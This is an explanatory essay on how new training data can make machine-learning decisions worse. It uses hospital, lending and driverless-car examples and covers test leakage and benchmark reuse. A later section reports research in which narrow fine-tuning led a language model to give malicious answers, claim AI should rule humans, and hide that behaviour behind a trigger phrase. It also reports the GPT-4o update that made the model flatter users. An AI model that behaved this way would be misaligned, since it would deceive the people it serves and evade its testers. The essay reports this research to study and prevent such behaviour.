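If only the mix of patients has changed, the hospital can give more weight to past patients of the kinds that have become more common. This requires a good estimate of how the mix has changed, and it fails for kinds of patients that never appeared in the old data. The hospital can also widen the margin whenever too many recent ranges miss the actual length of stay. That works well for hospital stays, where the outcome is known within days or weeks, but the lender would have to wait two years to learn that its margins were too narrow.

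### What to do with an unfamiliar case

A system that flags an unfamiliar case needs another way to handle it, such as abstaining from a decision, handing the case to a person, or acting more cautiously. The best choice depends largely on how much time there is. A lender can send an application to a loan officer and reply next week, but an aircraft in flight can't wait for someone to review a photograph.

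False alarms can cancel out much of the benefit of handing cases over to a person. The system in the earlier example decides 99.5% of familiar cases and 60% of novel ones correctly, and 1% of cases are novel, so it makes about 90 mistakes in 10,000 cases. Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar cases and 80% of novel ones, and a person decides all the flagged cases with 95% accuracy. The person receives 80 novel cases and 495 familiar ones, so 86% of the alarms are false. Mistakes on the flagged novel cases fall from 32 to 4, but mistakes on the flagged familiar ones rise from about 2 to 25, because the system is more accurate than the person on familiar cases. The total falls only from 90 to 84, and if the person were right 90% of the time, it would rise to about 113.

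A less sensitive detector might lead to fewer mistakes overall. If it flagged only 1% of familiar cases and 50% of novel ones, the total would be about 76 mistakes with the 95% accurate person. However, about 22 of them would be on novel cases, compared with 12 for the more sensitive detector. A hospital or an airline might accept more mistakes overall to have fewer on novel cases, if those were likely to do much more harm. The choice of threshold therefore depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is, as with the lender's threshold for approving loans.

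False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. Self-employed applicants are rare in the lender's records and have unusual finances, so they are often far from the nearest past borrower. A rule that refers distant cases to a loan officer would make these applicants wait longer, though it might also protect them from bad automated decisions. The lender should record how often it refers each group and how those cases turn out.

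The person who takes over may also be wrong, like the remote assistant who gave the Waymo car in Austin a wrong answer about the school bus. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that people may trust a system too much or too little. It also asks whether people can realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions. The most automated systems covered by EASA's draft may have nobody present to take over.

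Slowing down is often a good choice for a car because it reduces the harm a mistake could do and gives the sensors time to collect more information, which may show that an unclear shape is an ordinary traffic cone. Stopping on a freeway can be dangerous, so developers need to test cautious behaviour as carefully as normal driving. If a type of case keeps causing trouble, developers can narrow the written domain instead, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways.

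### New in a way that nobody listed

A serious objection to all these methods is that a case may be within the limits on every listed variable and still be new in a way that matters. For example, a car may be on a permitted road, in daylight and dry weather, at a permitted speed, when a police officer starts to direct traffic by hand. If the written domain does not mention police officers, the car is still inside it. A detector that uses the camera images might flag the scene as unusual, but one that checks only the listed variables could not.

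Linnenbrink and colleagues describe the same problem for maps. If a model lacks an important feature, a new region may look familiar on the features the model uses, even though those features relate to the outcome differently there. The area of applicability would then include that region.

EASA's main safeguard is an expert review of whether the list of parameters is correct and complete. This should catch many omissions, but experts can miss some, so operators need to monitor outcomes as well as inputs. If mistakes become more common while every input looks familiar, something outside the list has probably changed.

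A crude variable such as place or date can stand in for causes that nobody has measured. Linnenbrink and colleagues argue that geographic distance is useful for this reason, even when the model's features look similar to those in the training data. By the same reasoning, a hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere should at first treat all its patients as novel cases, however familiar their records look. It could run the model without acting on the predictions until it has enough local outcomes to estimate the model's error.

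## How adding data can make decisions worse

A hospital with few outcomes of its own may want to add cases from other hospitals. Whether this helps depends on how many it adds and how much they differ from its own.

Suppose the hospital wants to estimate the average of some measurement among its patients. The measurement has a variance of 1, so with 100 cases the expected squared error of the estimate is 1/100, or 0.01. The hospital then adds 100 cases from a second hospital, where the true average differs by b. The random part of the error falls to 1/200, or 0.005. But half of the cases now come from a population whose average is off by b, which shifts the estimate by b/2. The expected squared error becomes

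0.005 + b²/4

If b is 0.1, the extra cases reduce the error to 0.0075. If b is 0.3, they raise it to 0.0275, nearly three times what it was without them.

In general, a hospital with n cases of its own gains from pooling them with m outside cases only if

b² < 1/n + 1/m

With 100 cases from each hospital, the limit for b is about 0.14. With 10,000 from each, it is about 0.014, so a hospital with plenty of data should be more selective about what it adds. If a hospital has 100 cases and b is 0.3, adding ten outside cases lowers the error very slightly, to 0.0098, but adding a million raises it to about 0.09. *CTRL Your Shift* (2025) finds the same trade-off for trained models, where a large outside source does more damage because it makes up more of the training data.

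The hospital could avoid the harm by giving the outside cases less weight. At b = 0.3, the best weight for the second hospital's average is about 9%, which lowers the error to 0.0091. But choosing the best weight requires knowing b. The hospital can estimate b from the difference between the two sample averages. The standard error of that estimate is √(1/n + 1/m), which is also the limit that b must stay under. The hospital therefore can't reliably tell from the samples whether a b near the limit is above or below it.

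### Adding one intensive-care unit to another

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tested this trade-off on models that predict whether intensive-care patients will die. They drew 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients from each of 12 US hospitals in a large public database. They trained models on pairs of hospitals and measured how often a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived.

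The results varied widely. For a logistic regression, adding patients from hospital 443 raised this figure by 8 percentage points at hospital 243 but lowered it by 1 point at hospital 420.

To find out which hospitals are worth adding, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. An output near 50% means the records are similar, and they differ more as it approaches 100%. This score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in performance when a model trained at one hospital was moved to the other. It is a weak guide, accounting for only about 9% of the variation, but differences in the patients' age, race, sex and death rates showed no significant correlation. The score worked equally well when computed without the outcomes, so a hospital could use it before paying to collect them. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) addresses the same question.

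At hospital 199, a model trained on local patients ranked pairs correctly 84.2% of the time. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 85.5%, adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 82.6%, and adding a mixture from all the hospitals left it at 84.2%. The effect also depended on the type of model. At hospital 443, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

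Overall results could improve while results for some patients got worse. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals lowered accuracy for the worst-served group from 75% to 50%. The same strategy raised it from 58% to 83% at hospital 443. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the drop at hospital 199, so neither figure is strong evidence of what would happen elsewhere.

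### When the model recognises the hospital

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy for the worst-served group. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images, and nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. For each label, they trained one model on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both models on held-out images from the two collections. They scored four groups separately (images with and without the disease from each collection) and reported the lowest accuracy.

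Adding the second image collection lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 tasks (43%). When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of training images the same, this accuracy fell in 51% of tasks. The added images came from one of the two sources in the test, so this was close to the best case for adding data.

This happens because the collections differ in how common each disease is. In the MIMIC collection, 6.8% of images have a pneumonia label, compared with 1.3% in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Suppose an X-ray has a shadow that is 20 times as common with pneumonia as without it. The probability of pneumonia is then 59% at MIMIC's rate and 21% at NIH's. A model trained only on MIMIC images would give about 59% for either source and report pneumonia. A model trained on both, if it can tell the sources apart, would report pneumonia in the MIMIC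 image and miss it in the NIH image, although the lungs look the same.

Networks can easily tell data sources apart. Compton and colleagues found that networks trained only to detect disease also learned features that identified the source almost perfectly, even for collections absent from their training. A network trained directly to distinguish images in MIMIC and one other collection from those in the remaining two was right 99.6% of the time using an 8-by-8-pixel patch.

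The models seem to have used the hospital as a shortcut. In 37 of the 47 tasks where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose for the groups that a guess based on the hospital would get right and fell for the groups it would get wrong. Losses also tended to be larger when the added collection had less disease than the original.

Using the source can reduce the total number of errors as long as disease rates stay the same. This may be why an earlier study by Zech and colleagues found that training on two hospitals improved average performance, a result Compton and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who looks only at the average would therefore add the data, and the model would miss more sick patients at the hospital with less disease. Setting a separate cutoff for each hospital might catch some of them.

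Compton and colleagues discarded images until the disease was equally common in both sources. Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 tasks where adding data had hurt, but training on the balanced pair beat training on a single hospital's data in only 33 of those. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 tasks where adding data had helped, probably because it removed useful images.

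A more recent study of breast screening shows a larger loss. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started with 5,997 examinations from a Canadian screening programme, where suspicious findings are rare. They added abnormal mammograms from two other collections to give the model more positive examples. The share of image pairs the model ranked correctly on Canadian test images fell from 73.7% to 64.4% with one collection, 64.0% with the other and 62.0% with both. At a fixed cutoff, the share of suspicious images it detected fell from 66% to 53–55%.

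Every added image was abnormal and every normal image was Canadian, so an image's source helped predict its label, as in the first COVID-19 dataset. The same network could tell almost perfectly which collection an image came from, even after the images were processed identically. The design was extreme, and the researchers trained only the last layer of one network, so a fully trained model might lose less performance.

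### Learning curves that get worse

Adding data can also make decisions worse when every added case comes from the same source. A learning curve plots a model's average error on new cases against the number of training cases. Most people expect this error to fall steadily as training cases are added.

Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, trained more than 20 kinds of model on samples of many sizes from 72 carefully chosen datasets. About 11% of the resulting learning curves became significantly worse at some point as data was added. Some of these may be noise, since the test could wrongly flag up to 5% of curves, but the results depended strongly on the kind of model. The share of curves that either worsened or improved in sudden jumps was 1.5% for decision trees, 5.3% for logistic regression and 27.9% for simple neural networks. Putting the features on a common scale largely fixed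 the problem for the neural networks but not for most of the other models.

*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) describes two common patterns. In one, called peaking, the error rises to a maximum as training cases are added, often when the number of cases is close to the number of features, and then falls. For example, a straight line has two adjustable numbers, so a lender can fit it exactly to two borrowers with different incomes. If their incomes differ by $1,000 and only one of them defaulted, the line changes the predicted risk by 100 percentage points per $1,000. Fitting the line to more borrowers would average out such chance differences.

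In dipping, a model's error starts to rise as data is added and never recovers, even with unlimited data. This can happen when none of the rules available to the model is right and training improves a different score from the one used to judge the model.

Other curves get worse for neither reason. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, proved that some standard methods can get worse with more data at any sample size, even when judged by the score they were trained on. One of their examples is small enough to calculate. A formula multiplies a single feature by a number h, and the right answer is always 1. The feature is usually 0.1 but occasionally 1. If the rare value occurs once in 1,000 cases, the expected squared error is as follows:

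| Training cases | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.095 |
| Unlimited | 0.074 |

The common cases alone give h = 10, which is exactly right for them. A single rare case among 100 pulls h down to about 5.5, so the formula predicts 0.55 instead of 1 for nearly everyone. A sample of 100 is more likely than a sample of 10 to contain a rare case, but is still too small to give that case its proper weight. The error is partly due to the formula, because one with a constant term could predict 1 every time.

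Peaking can occur even when the model has the right form, but for some such models, more data always lowers the average error. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves this for several standard settings, including fitting a normal distribution to normally distributed data. Each additional case lowers the average error by less than the one before. Versions of the language model GPT-5.2 Pro found all the proofs, which settle a question that Loog and colleagues raised in 2019.

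A model getting worse after an update therefore doesn't prove that the new cases were bad. The developer can check whether the learning curve was already irregular by retraining on random subsets of the old data.

### Outcomes known only for approved applicants

A lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refuses, so each year's new data cover only people the previous model approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from lending, medical testing, child welfare, hiring and policing.

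Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues could measure the problem in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) because a consumer lender, Monedo, had approved some applicants at random. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the normal way, 39% were bad risks, compared with 66% of the 1,967 in the random sample.

They also simulated a lender that repeatedly approves applicants, adds the outcomes to its data and retrains its model. When they tested the model on previously accepted applicants, 1.4% of the loans it would approve appeared to be bad. The true share, measured on a representative sample, was 21%. The model improved as the data grew, but it remained worse than one that also learned from rejected applicants' outcomes.

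Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes by guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. Training on bad guesses can make a model worse than leaving rejected applicants out. On Monedo's records, a model trained only on accepted applicants ranked pairs of borrowers correctly 80% of the time. This fell to 67% when Kozodoi and colleagues added the rejected applicants and labelled them all as defaulters. Their own method adds only selected rejected applicants, and in the simulation it recovered about a quarter of the loss caused by the missing outcomes. They found more benefit in correcting the test by including rejected applicants and averaging over their likely outcomes.

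Approving some applicants at random lets a lender observe real outcomes, but it is expensive. With the figures assumed in the first section ($5,000 lost on a default and $500 earned on a repaid loan), approving people with a 66% default rate would lose an average of about $3,130 per loan. The lender could reduce the cost by making the random loans small or limiting them to applicants just above its risk threshold, although it would then learn less about everyone else.

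### Predictions that change the next training set

A model can also change the outcomes it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors act on a warning and prevent the low blood pressure, the records understate the patient's risk, as they did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. The model then appears to have overestimated that risk.

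Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients a year, and its model flags 200 of them. Without extra treatment, 100 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Doctors give the extra treatment to every flagged patient, which prevents 80% of the deteriorations in that group.

| Measure | Without treatment prompted by the model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 100 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
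| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Share of flagged patients who deteriorate | 50% | 10% |
| Share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged | 83% | 50% |

The model is as good as before and has prevented 80 deteriorations, but both of its scores have fallen sharply. When the hospital retrains on these records, the new model learns that patients like those flagged have a 10% risk. If the threshold for an alert is 20%, it stops flagging them, doctors stop giving the extra treatment, and the 80 deteriorations happen again. The following year's data would show the high risk again, so yearly retraining could switch the alerts on and off indefinitely.

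In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect with a published hospital model. The model's measured performance dropped sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although its true performance had not changed. They warn that hospitals might update or abandon a working model as a result.

One remedy is to hide the alerts for some randomly chosen patients, but that may deny them useful care. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the treatment prevented and add them back before scoring the model. In their simulations, the resulting scores were close to the model's true performance. The method depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect and applies only to models that make a single yes-or-no prediction per patient.

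*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of a model that predicts which people in Scotland will need emergency hospital care. Family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might act on them, so the records used to build later versions may reflect those actions.

Feedback can also confirm a bad prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a group of patients will die whatever doctors do, and doctors therefore withhold a treatment that would have saved some of them. The patients die, and the new records make the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* studies such models, which cause harm but stay accurate after deployment. It also finds that when a model gets worse at ranking patients, this can be a sign that using it has helped them.

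A more direct loop can form when developers train a text or image generator on its own output. Suppose 1% of cases are of a rare kind, and each generation of the model learns only from 100 cases produced by the last. There is a 37% chance that the first 100 include no rare case, and once the kind has disappeared, it can't return. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* cites work by Kazdan and colleagues (2025), who found that models reliably deteriorated when generated data replaced real data, but could stay stable when it was added to the real data.

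Updating a model can still be worthwhile despite these loops. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data with versions retrained every six months. Over 2018 to 2023, the retrained versions ranked 89.3% of patient pairs correctly, compared with 87.5% for the original model. Much of the original model's decline came after 2020.

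### Forgetting under continued training

Retraining a large model from scratch on all the data takes a lot of computation, so developers often continue training an existing model on new cases alone. The model may then lose abilities it already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two adjustable numbers, u and v, can show how adding data makes decisions worse. In this example, a certain shadow means disease on a hospital's old scanner, where the right score is 1, but is a harmless artefact on its new scanner, where the right score is 0. The model scores the shadow as u on the old scanner and u + v on the new one. After training on images from the old scanner, u = 1 and v = 0.

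The hospital now continues training on new images only. The score for these is u + v, so training lowers both numbers equally until they sum to 0, at u = 0.5 and v = −0.5. The model now scores images from the new scanner correctly, but its score for diseased patients on the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The new data was consistent with the old rule, since u = 1 and v = −1 would have given correct scores on both scanners. Training did not reach those values because it included no old images to penalise the change in u.

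Developers can prevent this by mixing old cases into the new training data, if they still have those cases and include the kinds that matter. They can also limit how far each number may move from its old value, but this slows learning of the new cases.

The effects of safety training can weaken in the same way. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, cited earlier, notes that fine-tuning can make a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful.

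### Narrow training with broad effects

New training data can also change a language model's behavior on subjects far from those the data appears to cover. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with computer code and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. When the researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, some of its answers were malicious, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should rule over humans. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

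In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and deceiving the user seems to have mattered. Many rules fit the 6,000 examples, including "insert flaws into code" and "act against the user", and training apparently moved the model partly towards the second, broader rule.

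Betley and colleagues also trained a version on data in which the code was insecure only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. That model behaved badly on other subjects only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

The 20% figure applies to questions chosen because they brought out the behaviour, and the effect was weaker in the open-weight models the researchers tried. But the effect does not depend on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

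The change can be reversed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers restored normal answers with further training on a few hundred harmless examples. They also found that a pattern of internal activity, associated with morally dubious characters in the training text, strongly influenced the behaviour. But a developer would have to notice the problem before correcting it, and one who had added only coding examples might test only coding.

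### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this kind of problem with GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people were using in ChatGPT. An update released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In this stage of training, the model produces replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

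Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, and a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If user ratings have a weight of 20%, the honest reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If their weight rises to 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. This can happen even if the ratings accurately record what users liked in the moment. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

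Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose the good results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a model trained to please users tends to do well when users are asked whether they like it.

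By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It has not published a comparison that removes one change at a time, so how much the thumbs-up signal contributed to the problem is unknown.

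OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future.

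## Keeping test data sound as the dataset grows

OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update partly because no release test measured it. Even a test that measures the right thing can become unreliable if copies of its cases get into the training data or developers tune their models to its results.

### What the training data can show

Scoring a model on its own training cases is useful as long as nobody treats the result as its accuracy on new cases. Suppose a driverless-car company adds 500 scenes of stopped school buses, and the retrained model still gets 200 of them wrong. The company then knows, without a fresh test, that the new data has not had the intended effect. If the model gets all 500 right, the company has learned much less, because the model may have memorised the scenes. Scoring the older training cases again can also reveal forgetting, although a model may remember those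 exact cases and still do worse on similar ones.

The lender can also check which cases its training data cover. For example, it can count the self-employed borrowers without fitting a model, but it can't determine from that count how many would be enough.

A model can also help find wrong labels. The lender can train one on nine-tenths of its loans, use it to predict the labels of the rest, and have staff check the loans where a confident prediction disagrees with the label. The loans being predicted have to stay out of training, because a model may memorise a wrong label. Researchers recently used such disagreements to check MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models. They ran 12 models on 5,406 questions and found wrong answer keys in 63 of 69 disputed cases, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The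 models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases.

A person still has to decide which answer is right, since models that use the same shortcut can give the same wrong answer. The method also misses errors that follow a pattern, such as those in the earlier example of prejudiced hiring decisions.

### One new batch of loans

Suppose the lender now knows the outcomes of 12,000 more loans, all made in one year. It first checks where the records came from and what their labels mean. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) lists four qualities of data that matter here: accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness. One branch might record a default after 60 days without payment and another after 90. The batch might also omit loans that the lender sold to a debt collector, most of which were defaults. Staff can compare a random sample of labels with the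 original files. If they find no errors in 200, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1.5%.

Next, the lender compares the batch with its existing data. It removes duplicates, looks for values outside the old ranges, and can train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, as Shen and colleagues did with hospitals. If the default rate has doubled, the lender needs to find out whether borrowers have changed or only the way branches record defaults.

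The lender then divides the batch between training, validation and test data before anyone fits a model to it or does any preparation that uses the whole batch, such as choosing features or copying rare cases. If the lender copied each default ten times and then split the records at random, nearly every default in the test data would have a copy in the training data.

Some customers have several loans, which should all go into the same set. The lender can calculate a fixed number from each customer's ID and use it to assign half of its customers to training, a sixth to validation and a third to testing. If a customer returns years later, the new loan then goes into the same set as the earlier ones. If the lender instead reshuffled all 72,000 loans, about 10,000 of the loans that its current model was trained on would end up in the new test data, and the model's score would be too high.

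Finally, the lender uses the last three months of the batch, about 3,000 loans, only for testing. Some of these loans went to people whose earlier loans are in the training data, so the lender scores those loans separately, as a returning-customer group.

### Random, grouped and time-ordered splits

The three ways of dividing data answer different questions.

| Split | How it works | Question it answers |
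|---|---|---|
| Random | Assigns each record separately | How well does the model do on more records from the same people and period? |
| Grouped | Keeps all records from one person, hospital or other unit on the same side | How well does it do on new people or hospitals? |
| Time-ordered | Trains on earlier records and tests on later ones | How well would a model built at that time have done in the following period? |

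Suppose a hospital has five X-rays of each patient and sends 80% of the images to training at random. For any test image, the chance that at least one of the patient's other four images is in training is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. A model could recognise a patient by an old rib fracture and repeat the diagnosis it learned for that person. Keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of the split prevents this. However, grouping by patient does not test how the model performs at a new hospital, because patients from every hospital are still on both sides.

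A grouped split can also be too strict. If the hospital will use the model only to follow existing patients, their earlier images will be available in real use. The best test would be to train the model on those earlier images and score it on later ones.

Time-ordered splits can still leak future information when labels arrive late. Suppose the lender tests on loans made from January 2024. On that date, it knew the two-year outcomes only of loans made before January 2022. If it trains on loans from 2023, the model learns from defaults that were still unknown when the test applicants applied. A realistic test would therefore leave out two years of loans between training and testing. That test covers only one period, so the lender could repeat it with several starting dates.

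### Leakage

Training on defaults from the future is an example of leakage, in which a model is trained or selected with information it would not have in use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 reviews that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. By May 2024, Princeton University's updated list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields.

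These counts come from reviews that reported errors, so they do not show what share of all research has the problem. They may well be too low even for the fields reviewed, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe eight types of leakage. Several occur when researchers don't properly separate training and test data, for example when duplicates appear in both or when researchers prepare the two together. A model may also use a feature that gives away the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. In other cases, the test data do not represent the population the researchers make claims about. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its score was probably too high.

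Correcting leakage can overturn a conclusion. Several papers in leading journals had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in every such paper they reviewed. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

Under one proposed checklist, researchers answer 21 questions about possible leakage and justify each answer. The checklist cannot settle every case, because deciding whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the subject. For example, it takes medical knowledge to judge that a patient's prescriptions would be a reasonable feature for predicting a stroke.

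### How repeated use wears out a test set

Developers can also learn about the test data from their models' scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They created 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin flip, so no rule can be right more than half the time on new cases.

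The simulated analyst selected the 500 features that correlated most strongly with the label in the training data, then kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the held-out data. Each remaining feature matched the held-out labels slightly by chance, and together they gave a model that was right on over 63% of the held-out cases but only 50% of fresh cases.

The lender can extend the first section's formula for testing one model, n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), to allow for reuse. If it fixes H models in advance, it can divide the risk δ equally among them:

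n ≥ ln(2H/δ) / (2ε²)

For 32 models, a gap ε of one percentage point and a risk δ of 5%, ln(1,280) is about 7.15, so the lender needs about 36,000 cases, only about twice as many as for one model.

The number is much higher if each result influences the next model. Suppose the developers learn only whether each model passed or failed. The first model is fixed, but they might build either of two second models, depending on the result, and any of four third models. Over 32 rounds there are 2³² − 1 possible models, or about 4.3 billion. The developers will build only 32 of them, but nobody knows in advance which, so the guarantee has to cover them all:

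n ≥ ln(2 × 2^H / δ) / (2ε²)

This gives about 129,000 cases. The lender has only 20,000 test loans, so the margin is about 1.3 percentage points if it fixes all 32 models in advance and 2.5 points if it uses each result to design the next model.

The lender could instead collect a new test set for every model. That would take 32 × 36,000 cases, or more than 1.1 million, by the formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019).

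These figures are close to those for ease.ml/ci, a system that automatically tests each new version of a model. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) calculate that 32 evaluations require 40,355 test cases if developers do not see the results and 133,930 if they see whether each version passes or fails. Renggli and colleagues allow a 1% risk of error, compared with the lender's 5%, which raises the numbers, but they guard against error in only one direction, which lowers them. With a 5% risk, their formulas would give about 32,300 and 125,900.

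Labelling that many cases takes a lot of work, but developers often want to know only whether a new model is better than the old one. The two models usually agree on most cases, and labels for those cases don't affect the comparison. If the models differ on at most 10% of cases, Renggli and colleagues calculate that 32 evaluations at a 0.01% risk of error need about 29,000 cases when results are hidden and 67,000 when they are visible. The standard calculation gives about 267,000 and 642,000. If people label only the cases on which the models disagree, each new version needs 2,188 labels, or about three hours' work at five seconds a label.

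Another option is to replace the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, every result on that set is a failure, so the developers' choices can follow only one path, and the smaller number of cases is enough. When a test set can no longer be relied on for testing, ease.ml/ci prompts developers to supply a new one and lets them use the old one as validation data.

Developers learn more from exact scores than from a pass or fail result. Medical researchers, who often have small test sets, therefore have a reason to release less detail. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops methods that limit this detail when approving successive changes to an algorithm. In its experiments, these methods prevented overfitting to the test data and approved more of the acceptable changes than existing methods did.

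Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. Developers submit each question about a model to a program that compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns the training result, so the developers learn only that the results roughly agree. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The program stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of these noisy results, so developers who rarely overfit can ask a great many questions.

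In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout estimated the model's accuracy to within its tolerance of four percentage points. The settings were looser than the proof requires, so the experiment shows that the method can work in practice but does not test the guarantee.

### The ImageNet retest

All these sample sizes allow for the worst case, in which developers' every choice exploits the test set as much as possible. Ordinary developers may do much less harm. ImageNet was a good place to check this because researchers had compared image-recognition models on the same photographs for almost ten years.

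Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

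The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than older models did. If repeated use of the old photographs had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers had had the longest time to tune them to those photographs. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models' ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that overfitting through reuse was an unlikely explanation for the drop.

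Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) similarly found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors repeatedly checked their progress on one test set, but a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) develops one explanation, that models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing another similar model reveals little more about the test data. It also cites earlier work showing that better guarantees are possible if developers check only whether they have beaten the previous best result and ignore failed attempts.

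The makers of the original dataset had kept photographs that most human annotators agreed were correctly labelled. Recht and colleagues matched the new photographs to the originals on this agreement, but they estimated it from only about ten annotators per photograph, so new photographs with the same scores as originals tended to be harder. Suppose nine in ten people would accept the label of a clear photograph, but only half would accept the label of an unclear one. Suppose also that 90% of the originals are clear, but only half of the new candidates are. If seven out of ten annotators accept a photograph's label, the chance that the photograph is clear is 82% for an original but only 33% for a new candidate.

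Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, asked 40 annotators about each photograph and found this kind of bias. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Even a careful copy of a test set can therefore differ in difficulty by several points, which is more than many updates gain.

### Benchmarks in the training data

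The ImageNet result is less reassuring for language models, because their training text may contain the test. A pass or fail gives developers one bit of information, while the answer key to 500 questions with four options each contains 1,000 bits. A model can memorise that key without anyone intending to cheat.

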